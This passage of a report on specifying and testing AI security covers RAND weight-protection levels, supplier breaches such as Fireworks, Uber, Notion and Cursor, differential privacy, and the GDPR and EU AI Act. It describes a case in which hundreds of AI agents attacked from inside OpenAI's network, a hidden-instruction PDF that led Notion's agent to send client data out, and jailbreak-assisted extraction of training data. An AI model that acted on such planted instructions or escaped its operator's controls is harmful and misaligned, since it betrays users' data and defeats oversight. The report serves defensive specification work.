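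METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation (METR, 2026). METR took no payment from OpenAI. The two organisations counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. Their investigation focused on one week and did not cover a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

RAND's classes don't fit this attack well. The 700 agents would fall between OC4 and OC5 by headcount, but they worked for days instead of years and had no help from a state. Copies of one model also tend to share its weaknesses, so 700 of them may have a narrower range of skills than 100 specialists. More importantly, the agents started on OpenAI's computers. RAND's insiders are people a company can vet and train, but an agent needs different controls, such as strict limits on which other machines and agents it can contact.

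Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic now plans to watch for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. A vendor that claims SL3 should have to say whether its threat model includes the AI agents on its own network.

### Proving that a company has reached a level

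Suppose the retailer's vendor says its weights are at SL3. An auditor could find every measure on RAND's list in place and still miss an old copy on a poorly protected server. RAND gives theft by that route a score of 3 for OC3 attacks and 5 for attacks by states. Spending more on software defences can't make up for such a gap.

A checklist also covers only known attack routes. RAND assumes that states have methods unknown to the experts it interviewed, partly because states have kept other methods secret for years or decades. The reason for adding several independent layers is that one of them may stop an attack nobody anticipated.

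The lack of any known theft is weak evidence too. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and the most capable intruders often stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. If there was a 20% chance that someone stole the weights last year, and the vendor would have noticed 30% of such thefts, then noticing nothing lowers the chance of a theft only to about 15%.

The most direct evidence would come from hiring people to attempt the theft, but the cost rises with the security level. To show with 95% confidence that a system stops 90% of attacks, a vendor needs 29 independent attempts that all fail. At the full budget for each attacker class, these would cost up to $29 million for SL3, $290 million for SL4 and $29 billion for SL5. Nobody will run the SL5 test, so a claim of SL5 will have to depend on inspection and expert judgement. RAND's lists include testing by outside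 experts from SL2 upwards, and for SL3 they call for an elite team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code.

The security levels supply only requirements, so someone also has to check compliance and act on the results. In a later study of nuclear, chemical and health-care security, RAND identifies four things that make companies follow security standards: capable institutions, clear requirements, compliance checks, and enforcement.

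AI could make part of the testing much cheaper. At $168 a run, a vendor could attack its own network 299 times for about $50,000. If every attempt failed, the vendor could claim with 95% confidence that this particular AI attacker succeeds less than 1% of the time. It would have to repeat the test whenever a stronger model came out, and it would still need people to test whether guards would take bribes.

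## Specifying resistance to data breaches

A vendor that guards its model weights well can still lose its customers' data. The retailer's refund agent handles names, addresses, bank details and whatever else people type into the chat. The agent's vendor, the company that runs the model, and that company's suppliers may also hold copies.

The retailer could ask for a less than 1% chance of a breach each year, but no vendor could show that it had met this target. By the trial formula, showing this would take 299 years of operation without a breach, and the vendor would have to be sure it hadn't missed one. A checkable requirement has to cover each route by which data can get out and limit how much a thief could take.

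### Two break-ins at one supplier

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 businesses. Intruders got into its systems twice in October 2026.

Fireworks detected the first break-in on 6 October, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Someone had used the company's internal credentials to read environment variables, settings where programs often keep passwords and access keys. Fireworks' first notice reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or personal information, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*.

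On 9 October a supplier told Uber that an intruder had used the supplier's internal credentials to enter Uber's account. Uber confirmed to reporters that the supplier was Fireworks. By 13 October, Uber had found that the intruder had accessed its data on 7 October, according to Infobae's *Uber avisó a casi 150.000 conductores que hackers robaron datos* (2026). The data included images of driving licences and the names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers extracted from them. If both companies' dates are right, the theft happened a day after Fireworks detected the break-in.

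The other break-in came through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day someone used that access to reach the machines and run a program that exposed more customers' data. Fireworks says it noticed this the same day, but the intruders still reached tens of thousands of files, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*.

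Fireworks blames a criminal group that steals and sells access to AI models, a practice security researchers call LLMjacking. The theft of the customers' records may have been incidental.

The companies' accounts changed a good deal over the following weeks:

| Date | What the company reported |
|---|---|
| 9 October | Fireworks says an intruder read stored secrets, with no sign of access to personal information. |
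| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion, a maker of productivity software, that intruders reached a small set of data. It appears to be synthetic test data. |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that the intruders may have reached customers' data. |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms that the data include conversations with Notion's AI assistant. |
| 9 November | Fireworks' public notice adds billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete models. |
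| 10 November | Uber dates its notices to state authorities. The first three state counts that reporters find add up to 7,870 people. |
| By 24 November | An Uber filing in Oregon gives a total of 149,346 people. |

Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* adds that the thieves took model weights belonging to some customers, as well as payment histories and account balances.

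Each of these revisions made the breach look worse. Investigators often start by reporting only what they can prove, so an early notice is closer to a minimum than to an estimate. The retailer should require its suppliers to list everything the stolen credentials could have opened, and should treat all of it as stolen until the access records show otherwise. Notion did something close to this on 3 November, when it disconnected from Fireworks and deleted everything it kept there, even though it still believed that the intruders had seen only test data.

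### What the customers lost

Notion says the breach affected less than 1% of its workspaces. The stolen transcripts came from a feature that shows administrators how their staff use its AI assistant. Most of the transcripts didn't identify the writer or the workspace, but they contained whatever the writer had typed. On 11 November Notion revoked access keys it had found in customers' messages, according to Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026).

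Notion also says Fireworks had promised by contract not to keep its data, and doesn't explain in its notice why the transcripts were there. Fireworks says its service for running models keeps no data by default and that it found no sign of harm to that service. Both statements could be true if the transcripts were stored outside that service, for example on a development machine. A no-retention clause should therefore cover all of the supplier's systems, including those its engineers use for experiments.

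To check that the supplier meets the contract's deletion deadline, the retailer can send it fake conversations containing unique made-up names, then have an auditor search the supplier's storage for those names after the deadline. The search can still miss a copy on a forgotten machine.

Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes how a small leak led to a larger one at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to shared storage, and Fireworks exposed it. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. Some records contained passwords and keys that gave access to several of Cursor's internal tools. On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about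 11 hours.

Cursor's first notice, as reported in CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, dealt only with the extension. Cursor later traced the attack to Fireworks. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, the company says the stolen session records came from less than 0.05% of users and the exposed credentials belonged to less than 0.01% of customers. Those percentages are small, but the tampered extension may have reached up to 5,000 developers. A limit on the share of customers affected would not have covered this, so a requirement also needs to forbid passwords and keys in any data sent to a supplier.

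### What to demand of suppliers

Uber had set up alerts on the storage it shared with Fireworks, but none went off because the intruder used valid credentials. Ordinary encryption of stored files often fails against such an intruder too, because the system decrypts the files for anyone who logs in properly.

A cap on how much each credential can download would still have worked. Suppose Fireworks needed 5,000 licences a day and Uber had set a limit of 10,000. Copying the records of almost 150,000 people would then have taken 15 days. The retailer can test a cap like this in a few minutes by trying to exceed it.

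Decoys can also catch someone with valid credentials. The retailer can leave a fake access key among the real ones and raise an alarm whenever anyone uses it. The security firm Wiz followed two companies whose keys had leaked through the platforms attacked that autumn. In both cases someone tried the keys within 30 minutes, but heavy use didn't begin until the fourth day at one company and the seventh at the other. A decoy could have warned the companies days before the heavy use began. The alarm has to respond to a single call, because one group tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger its victims' alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026).

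A customer-service agent is itself a security risk if its credentials give access to too much data. In August 2025 thieves broke into Salesloft, which makes the website chatbot Drift, and took the credentials that let the chatbot pass information to the sales and support databases of Salesloft's customers. They then downloaded support records in bulk and searched them for passwords. Experts estimated that 700 or more organisations were affected (AJC, *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm*, 2025). One was the internet company Cloudflare, which found 104 of its own access tokens in its stolen support cases (Cloudflare, 2025).

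The refund agent needs to see only one order at a time, so its access key should give it access only to the order of the customer it is talking to. A tester can check this by using the agent's key to try to fetch other customers' orders.

The operator's own network needs the same kind of limits. Lin, writing for the hosting company Zeabur, describes an August 2026 attack that began with a flaw in one user's public service. The attacker crossed four boundaries between systems and read part of the main database, including customers' keys and passwords. Zeabur has since announced that it will close. To check for this kind of attack, the retailer could ask for an intrusion test in which the testers start from a compromised customer account and try to reach the transcripts. RAND's security levels would help specify the attacker's capabilities, though they grade the protection of model weights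 rather than transcripts.

Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used to study traffic on its developer platform's website, had a much milder breach in November 2025. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists what the thief may have taken: names, email addresses, rough locations, browser details and account identifiers. Mixpanel held no conversations, passwords, access keys or payment details, so the thief gained nothing that would give access to another system. However, names and email addresses help someone write a convincing fake message.

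OpenAI's notice first mentioned only users of the developer platform. In December OpenAI added a limited number of ChatGPT users, though it says it had already told everyone concerned. Mixpanel became aware of the intruder on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected dataset 16 days later, on 25 November. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

A supplier can't lose data it never receives, so the retailer should go through the data it shares with each supplier and ask why the supplier needs each field. It should also count its suppliers and their suppliers. If ten of them hold its data and each has an independent 2% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach that year is about 18%.

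### Prompts, logs and open storage

Engineers log prompts and answers so that they can investigate faults, and these logs also provide some of the evidence of failures that the retailer needs. But the logs can contain secrets, because people paste them into prompts and models repeat them in answers.

Logs can expose a system to attack if they record access tokens. This may have happened to LiteLLM, a program that passes requests from a company's software to various AI models. Its developers think an intruder took their engineers' tokens from the logs of their own LiteLLM installation in October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The logs recorded responses from Claude Code, which sometimes included a user's token. The intruder then used the tokens to publish a version of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys from anyone who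 installed it.

A requirement can be that software must filter out secrets before it writes anything to a log. To check this, a tester sends fake card numbers and keys through the agent and searches the logs for them. If none of 1,000 fakes appears, the tester can be 95% confident that the filter misses fewer than 0.3% of similar secrets. This result doesn't cover card numbers that customers spell out in words, which need a separate test.

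Some companies leave their storage open. In January 2025 the cybersecurity firm Wiz found more than a million lines of data from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek on the open internet, including chat logs and software keys. DeepSeek secured the data less than an hour after Wiz alerted it, but Wiz's technology chief thought others had probably found it too, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, cyber firm says*. At Chainstack, which runs blockchain infrastructure, an attacker got in through a monitoring tool that staff had set up for testing and left with its default password. The company detected the intrusion five days later, according to The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026).

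This route is the easiest to check, because a scan from outside the company can detect what an attacker could find. The retailer can require a daily scan of every address the vendor owns, including test systems, and require the vendor to fix any problems within hours. The scan should also cover public code. Wiz found working keys or other secrets on the code-sharing site GitHub for 65% of 50 leading AI companies, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*.

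### What the breach figures are worth

The 65% figure describes companies on a Forbes list of AI firms, so it may not hold for smaller ones. A leaked key also isn't yet a data breach. Other figures on AI-related breaches have similar problems.

Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI developers that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026. It found no flaw common to them all and too little evidence to attribute the incidents to one group. The count doesn't give an incident rate, because nobody has said how many such platforms there are or how many had undetected intrusions. It also treats each platform as one incident, although Fireworks alone exposed data from at least three well-known companies.

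Financial losses are just as hard to interpret. Google and its security firm Mandiant report bills of up to $1 million for unauthorized use of AI models. But companies tend to call in investigators when the damage is serious, so these cases are probably worse than average. Wiz estimated that the two thefts it followed cost more than $100,000 in total, but it used list prices, which large customers may not pay.

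Palo Alto Networks, another security company, found that data-loss incidents involving generative AI more than doubled in early 2025 and made up 14% of data-security incidents across online business software. If use of AI grew by the same factor, the risk per use stayed the same. These reports are most useful for deciding which data-loss routes to test.

### Agents that send data out

An agent can leak data without being attacked, as the one that told a customer about his risk flag did. An attacker can also cause a leak. In 2025 the security company CodeIntegrity made a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report but contained hidden instructions. When a user asked Notion's agent to summarise the file, the agent collected client data and used its web search tool to send it to an outside server, according to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak*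 (2025).

Notion responded by improving its detection of such instructions. It also required users to approve suspicious links and let administrators turn off web access. The last two measures are easier to specify because they work however the hidden text is worded. Even a search tool can leak data, because the agent has to send out a search phrase or a web address, and either can contain a customer's details.

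The retailer could therefore require that an agent which has read customer data can contact only addresses on a fixed list, enforced by an ordinary program. Testers can fill the database with fake customers, run the prompt-injection attacks they already use, and search everything that leaves the system for those customers' details. They should also check the destinations, because an agent can translate or encode a name so that a simple search misses it.

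The remaining channel is the reply to the customer, which the retailer can't close. If the customer is the attacker, the agent may tell them about somebody else's order. The restriction on the agent's key prevents most of these leaks, because the agent can't reveal an order it can't open.

### Training data that a model repeats

The vendor may want to train its model on the retailer's old conversations. A model can memorise parts of its training data and output them to strangers, and deleting the original file doesn't remove them from the weights.

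In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while, the model sometimes began to output passages from its training data instead, including people's contact details. About $200 worth of queries produced more than 10,000 different passages that matched text on the web word for word.

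Later models could still repeat much longer texts. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four models the opening of the first Harry Potter book and asked them to continue it (*Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, 2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the book nearly word for word and Grok 3 produced 70.3%, both without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% after a jailbreak, while GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%. Newer models have since replaced all four.

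A famous book is an extreme case because many copies of it are on the web. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that models produced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. A model is therefore much less likely to reproduce a single complaint to a shop than a passage from Harry Potter, but a standard paragraph containing an employee's phone number may appear in thousands of conversations. The requirement should oblige the vendor to remove duplicates before training.

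The vendor can also measure memorisation with canaries, made-up secrets that it plants in the training data. Suppose it adds the sentence "the access code is 482913" and trains the model. It then ranks all million six-digit codes by how likely the model is to complete the sentence with each. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2019) defines a canary's exposure as:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

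A planted code, or canary, has an exposure of about 20 if it ranks first and 1 if it ranks halfway down. If a model had memorised nothing, the canaries would land at random places in the ranking and their average exposure would be about 1.4. With 100 canaries, an average above about 1.7 would be a warning sign of memorisation. The result applies to secrets that look like the canaries and appear as often as they do.

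### Differential privacy

Canaries and extraction attacks find only the leaks that testers think to look for. Differential privacy is the only protection against this kind of leak with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee covers any attack on the finished model, including those not yet invented.

Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a certain person's record and the other doesn't. Let M be the training procedure, which uses some randomness, and let S be any set of models it might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S:

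Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, the procedure is almost as likely to produce any given model without the person's record as with it, so the model can reveal very little about whether the record was included.

When δ is zero, studying the model can multiply an attacker's odds that the person was in the data by at most e^ε. If the attacker starts with even odds, they can rise to at most 2.718 to 1 at ε = 1, a probability of about 73%. At ε = 8, they can rise to at most 2,981 to 1.

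| ε | Highest probability, starting from 50% | Highest probability, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.73% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 75% |

At ε = 8, a differential privacy guarantee allows an attacker to become almost certain whether a particular record was in the training data. Real attacks are usually far less successful than the guarantee allows, so a model trained at ε = 8 may be fairly private in practice. But the vendor would have to show this with tests, because the guarantee is too weak to establish it.

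A requirement should also set δ far below one divided by the number of people in the data. With δ at one in a million, a procedure could publish the complete file of one randomly chosen customer out of a million and still satisfy the definition, even with ε = 0.

In the usual method, the training program works out how much each example would change the model, cuts any large change down to a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. The noise makes the model less accurate. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model trained this way from the start, with ε of at most 2 and δ of about 10⁻¹⁰. Google gave it the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of passages from its training data and found no sign that it could continue them from memory. VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The retailer would probably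 do better to start with an ordinary model and use differential privacy only when training it further on customers' conversations.

The retailer also has to decide what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. If a customer wrote four messages and each counts as a separate record at ε = 2, the guarantee for the customer weakens to ε = 8. There is little protection for information that appears in many people's records, such as an office door code that staff mention every week.

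Differential privacy doesn't hide general patterns either. If customers in the data who return baby clothes often report a bereavement, the model can learn this and apply it to someone who was never in the data. The guarantee also covers only what the trained model reveals, so it wouldn't have helped Uber, Notion or Cursor, where the thieves took stored files.

### Grading by harm, amount and time

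Some data need more protection than others. FIPS 199, a US standard for federal agencies, grades information by the harm a failure would do. The grade is low if the adverse effect would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. Agencies grade confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, and a companion standard then assigns the whole system the highest of the three grades.

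Each grade has a baseline, a list of controls to start from. NIST's baselines contain 149 controls and enhancements for low-impact systems, 287 for moderate and 370 for high. An assessor can check each one by inspecting settings, interviewing staff and running tests. But as with the Orange Book, the grade doesn't give a breach rate.

The retailer could use the scheme to grade a parcel's delivery status as low, and a name with an address and bank details as moderate. Grading is hardest when the harm depends on whose data leaks. For most customers a leaked address is a nuisance, but for someone hiding from a violent partner it could be fatal. If the agent can't tell which customers are at risk, the retailer has to protect every address as if its owner might be.

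The type of information doesn't settle how much a thief can take. If an intruder copies everything in storage and everything that arrives before someone throws them out, then:

records exposed = records per day × (days kept + days the intruder stays)

The retailer gets a million refund requests a year, or about 2,740 a day. Chainstack took five days to detect its intruder. Vyro AI, which makes chatbot and image apps, left a server open for about 66 days before researchers found it, based on the dates in Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data*.

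| Conversations kept for | Exposed in 5 days | Exposed in 66 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 33,000 | 200,000 |
| 30 days | 96,000 | 263,000 |
| 2 years | 2,014,000 | 2,181,000 |

Cutting the storage period from two years to a week reduces the loss about 61-fold if the retailer detects the intruder in five days, but only 11-fold if detection takes 66 days. Vyro's server held no more than a week of logs at a time, but anyone who kept watching it could have collected over two months of prompts.

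The contract should therefore set separate limits on how long the vendor stores data, how long it takes to detect an intruder, and how long it then takes to shut the intruder out. Fireworks had already detected its first intruder when someone used its credentials to take Uber's data. A drill can measure the time to detect and the time to shut out. Testers steal a working credential without warning the vendor's staff, then record when somebody notices and when the credential stops working everywhere. One drill gives only a rough estimate, so the retailer might ask for four a year, some at night.

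### What the GDPR requires

The retailer isn't completely free to set these limits. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also applies to personal data in AI systems, and Britain has kept the same basic rules in its own version.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk". A company has to weigh the state of the art, the cost, the purpose of the processing, and how likely and how severe harm to people could be. The article mentions encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing of the security measures, but it doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. The duty applies both to the company that decides what the data is used for and to the supplier that handles it.

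Article 33 requires the retailer to report a breach to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A supplier must tell the retailer without undue delay, but Article 33 sets no limit in hours, so the retailer should set one in the contract. The retailer can supply details in stages, which helps when the facts change from week to week, as in Fireworks' breach. It must also keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only of high-risk breaches.

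Under European regulators' guidance, the 72 hours begin once a company is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data, and the company may investigate briefly first. The starting point can still be unclear. Fireworks warned Uber on 9 October, and Uber established on 13 October that the intruder had reached its data. If the GDPR had applied and the 72 hours had begun with the warning, the deadline would have passed on 12 October, a day before Uber knew what had happened. A company that gets a warning this specific would be wise to report at once and add details later.

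Under Article 34, the company must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. It doesn't have to if the stolen data were unreadable, for instance because they were encrypted, or if the company has since removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead. The theft of copies of driving licences would very probably count as high risk. Uber's letters are dated about a month after Fireworks' warning.

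In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-340/21 that a breach by outsiders doesn't by itself prove that an organization's security measures were inappropriate under Article 32 of the GDPR. Hackers had broken into the computers of Bulgaria's tax agency and published data on millions of people, and one of those people sued for compensation. The GDPR requires organizations to manage risk, not eliminate it. National judges have to examine the actual measures and decide whether they suited the risk.

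The ruling still requires the company to prove that its measures were appropriate. The company can't escape liability just because criminals did the damage, and a person's well-founded fear that someone will misuse their data can count as harm, even if nobody has done so yet. If thieves take the refund agent's transcripts, the retailer will need dated records of its scans, canary tests and drills, including the problems they found and how long those took to fix.

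## How laws and regulators word the requirement

The GDPR's phrase "appropriate to the risk" leaves the acceptable failure rate open, and most laws on AI do the same. Legislators have other options. A law can name the attacker that a system must withstand, make companies declare their own level of protection, require them to report incidents, or make them pay for harm afterwards. An inspector can check different things under each:

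| Form | How it might read for the refund agent | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate level | The agent must be appropriately secure. | Whether the vendor assessed the risks and can defend its choices |
| Named attacker | A lone fraudster with a week to spare must not get an undeserved refund. | Whether such a person succeeds in a test |
| Declared level | The vendor must publish its failure rate and how it measured it. | Whether a fresh test gives a similar rate |
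| Incident reports | The vendor must report any leak within 72 hours. | Whether the reports match the logs and customers' complaints |
| Liability | The vendor must pay for harm that its carelessness causes. | Nothing until harm occurs |

A requirement that names the attacker a system must withstand gives the clearest test, but its wording goes out of date as attackers improve. A vendor that must declare its failure rate complies even if the rate is poor, so the duty helps only if buyers compare the figures or a regulator can reject them. Incident reports cover only what the vendor notices, so a vendor that monitors its system badly will file fewer of them. Liability can cover harms that nobody thought to test for, but only if a victim can prove them. Most laws combine several of these forms.

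### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires an "appropriate" level of resistance from systems it classifies as high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups: safety components in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive purposes such as law enforcement, employment and credit scoring. An ordinary chatbot only has to disclose that it is an AI system, so Article 15 wouldn't apply to the refund agent. If the retailer also wanted the agent to decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would be judging creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use.

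*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the five paragraphs of Article 15. Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. The provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must meet this requirement, taking account of the system's purpose and the state of the art. The Act allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable, so a provider doesn't have to promise zero failures.

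Paragraph 2 puts no duty on providers. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods of measurement.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. This is the easiest part to check, because the buyer gets a stated level and some of the operating conditions. But the provider chooses the metric. If 20 of every 1,000 applicants would fail to repay, an agent that approves everybody is 98% accurate and prevents no bad debts. The retailer should ask how often the agent refuses people who would have repaid and how often it approves people who won't.

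Paragraph 4 deals with accidents and requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise inside it or in its surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, and one way to achieve robustness is through redundancy, such as backup plans. A second copy of the same model would be poor redundancy, since the two copies would often fail together.

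The paragraph also requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. For example, if the instalment agent wrongly refuses nearly everyone from one town, its new training data will have no repayment records for the people it refused, so the data can't correct the mistake.

Paragraph 5 deals with attacks. The system must be resilient against unauthorised outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must have ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem:

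- **Data poisoning** is tampering with training data, for instance by adding fake repayment records.
- **Model poisoning** is tampering with a component that someone else trained, as in the case of a hidden backdoor.
- **Adversarial examples**, or model evasion, are inputs that make the model go wrong, such as an application worded so that the agent approves it.
- **Confidentiality attacks** extract information about the training data or the model.
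- **Model flaws** are also on the list, but the Act doesn't define them.

### What the wording leaves unclear

Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 15 seems to demand more against accidents than against attacks. It requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attackers. They suggest that this makes sense because a provider has more control over its own faults than over other people's behaviour. That may be true, but an attack can do more harm, since a fraudster who finds a weakness in the instalment agent will use it repeatedly. "As resilient as possible" can't be meant literally, because a provider could always add one more check. Nolte and colleagues read the phrase together with the Act's other provisions, which allow a provider to balance one requirement against another.

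The word "consistent" has no definition either. Some variation in performance is unavoidable, and the Act doesn't specify how much is acceptable.

Providers could also choose measurements that make their systems look more robust. Researchers usually measure robustness by comparing accuracy on ordinary inputs with accuracy on altered ones. If the instalment agent's accuracy falls from 99% to 97% when applicants phrase things differently, the provider can report either that accuracy fell by two percentage points or that the error rate tripled. Nolte and colleagues call for research into this "robustness hacking" and want the standards to explain how to choose a metric.

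The Act regulates whole systems, while most robustness research concerns models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers should assess each component and then combine the results. This is reasonable, but the combined figure can be far too optimistic if the components make the same mistakes, as with the retailer's three checks on large refunds, so providers also need to test the assembled system.

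Nolte and colleagues propose that a weakness is "AI-specific" if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with fixed rules written by a person. Prompt injection is AI-specific because fixed rules don't follow instructions hidden in a receipt. A default password on a customer database is not, since it would still be a weakness after the model was replaced.

They also note that paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, although paragraph 4 and the GDPR require organisational measures too. Organisational measures such as staff training and access rules are important against intruders who use stolen passwords. The Act partly fills this gap by separately requiring businesses that use a high-risk system to take organisational measures to ensure they follow the system's instructions.

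Legislators have good reason to leave the required level open. An error rate that is tolerable in a system that marks exams would be far too high in one that controls a medical device. Methods of attack also change faster than legislation. A law passed in 2024 that set a maximum attack success rate would probably be out of date already. Nolte and colleagues accept that even technical standards can be hard to keep up to date.

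This argument is much stronger for leaving the required level of reliability open than for leaving the measurement method open. Regulators can let each provider justify its own failure rate and still require all providers to count failures the same way. Without a common method, two providers could both declare 99% accuracy and mean quite different things.

### New dates and late standards

Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026 to sensitive uses such as credit scoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. For safety components and other AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation's main reasons for the delay are that the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

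A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can also keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A vendor could launch the instalment agent in November 2027 and rely on this exemption. The exemption may not last long for AI products, because vendors often replace the underlying AI model, which could easily count as a significant change.

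The missing documents are harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the law it covers. According to the European Ombudsman, the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that these standards "form part of EU law" even though private organisations write them. Committees of engineers will therefore decide much of what "appropriate" means, though the Commission has to check their work.

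The Commission asked the standards bodies for harmonised standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard, on providers' quality management, had come out.

The standards for accuracy and robustness seem to be furthest behind. A guide from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, refers to a planned standard that would cover both, but they are now separate projects. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* project pages on robustness and accuracy list a start date of 4 August 2026 for both, 16 months before Article 15 applies to the instalment agent. AESIA's guide offers non-binding recommendations in the meantime.

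CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an attempt to publish standards sooner. If national members support a draft during the public enquiry, the two bodies can publish it without a final vote. They will address comments from the enquiry in the next edition, so a known weakness could stay in the first.

The cybersecurity standard is further along. The draft, prEN 18282, went out for enquiry in May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. It acknowledges that nobody can eliminate every risk, and it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. Its clauses give the details that make a claim of resistance testable. Separate clauses cover red-teaming and testing for poisoning, adversarial inputs and leaks of confidential information. Others cover what the attacker knows and the acceptance criteria,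 which are the results a system must achieve to pass.

Two features of the draft standard limit what compliance with it can prove. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in writing, so an inspector may have to judge an argument instead of a test result. The draft also leaves out conventional cybersecurity, so other standards would mostly cover a case like Uber's, in which a thief logged in with a stolen password and copied customers' files.

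Regulation 2026/1744 confirms that a high-risk system which meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the system's declaration of conformity covers them. This saves paperwork, but it doesn't apply to Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements.

### Article 55 and the models underneath

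The instalment agent's maker probably didn't train its own language model. The AI Act has separate rules for companies that provide general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The Act's introductory text lists threats including model theft, accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and circumvention of safety measures. Providers must also test their models against attack and document the results.

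Nolte and colleagues consider whether "adequate" is a lower standard than Article 15's "appropriate". The difference in wording is probably accidental, because French, German, Spanish and Italian use a single word for both, although "adequate" might be the lower standard in everyday English.

They also identify a more serious gap in Article 55, which contains no robustness requirement. A provider must protect its model from thieves and jailbreakers, but the article doesn't require the model to cope with noisy data or unfamiliar customers. So neither Article 15 nor Article 55 limits how often the original refund agent makes mistakes when no one is attacking it. The retailer has to rely on its contract and on more general laws.

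A voluntary Code of Practice explains some of Article 55's requirements in more detail. The European Commission notes that its chapter on safety and security concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The code's treatment of security changed considerably between the third draft, which the Commission published in March 2025, and the final version in July.

| | Third draft | Final code |
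|---|---|---|
| Minimum protection | At least RAND's SL3 | No numbered level |
| Who chooses the attackers | The code, through SL3 | The provider, in a written "Security Goal" |
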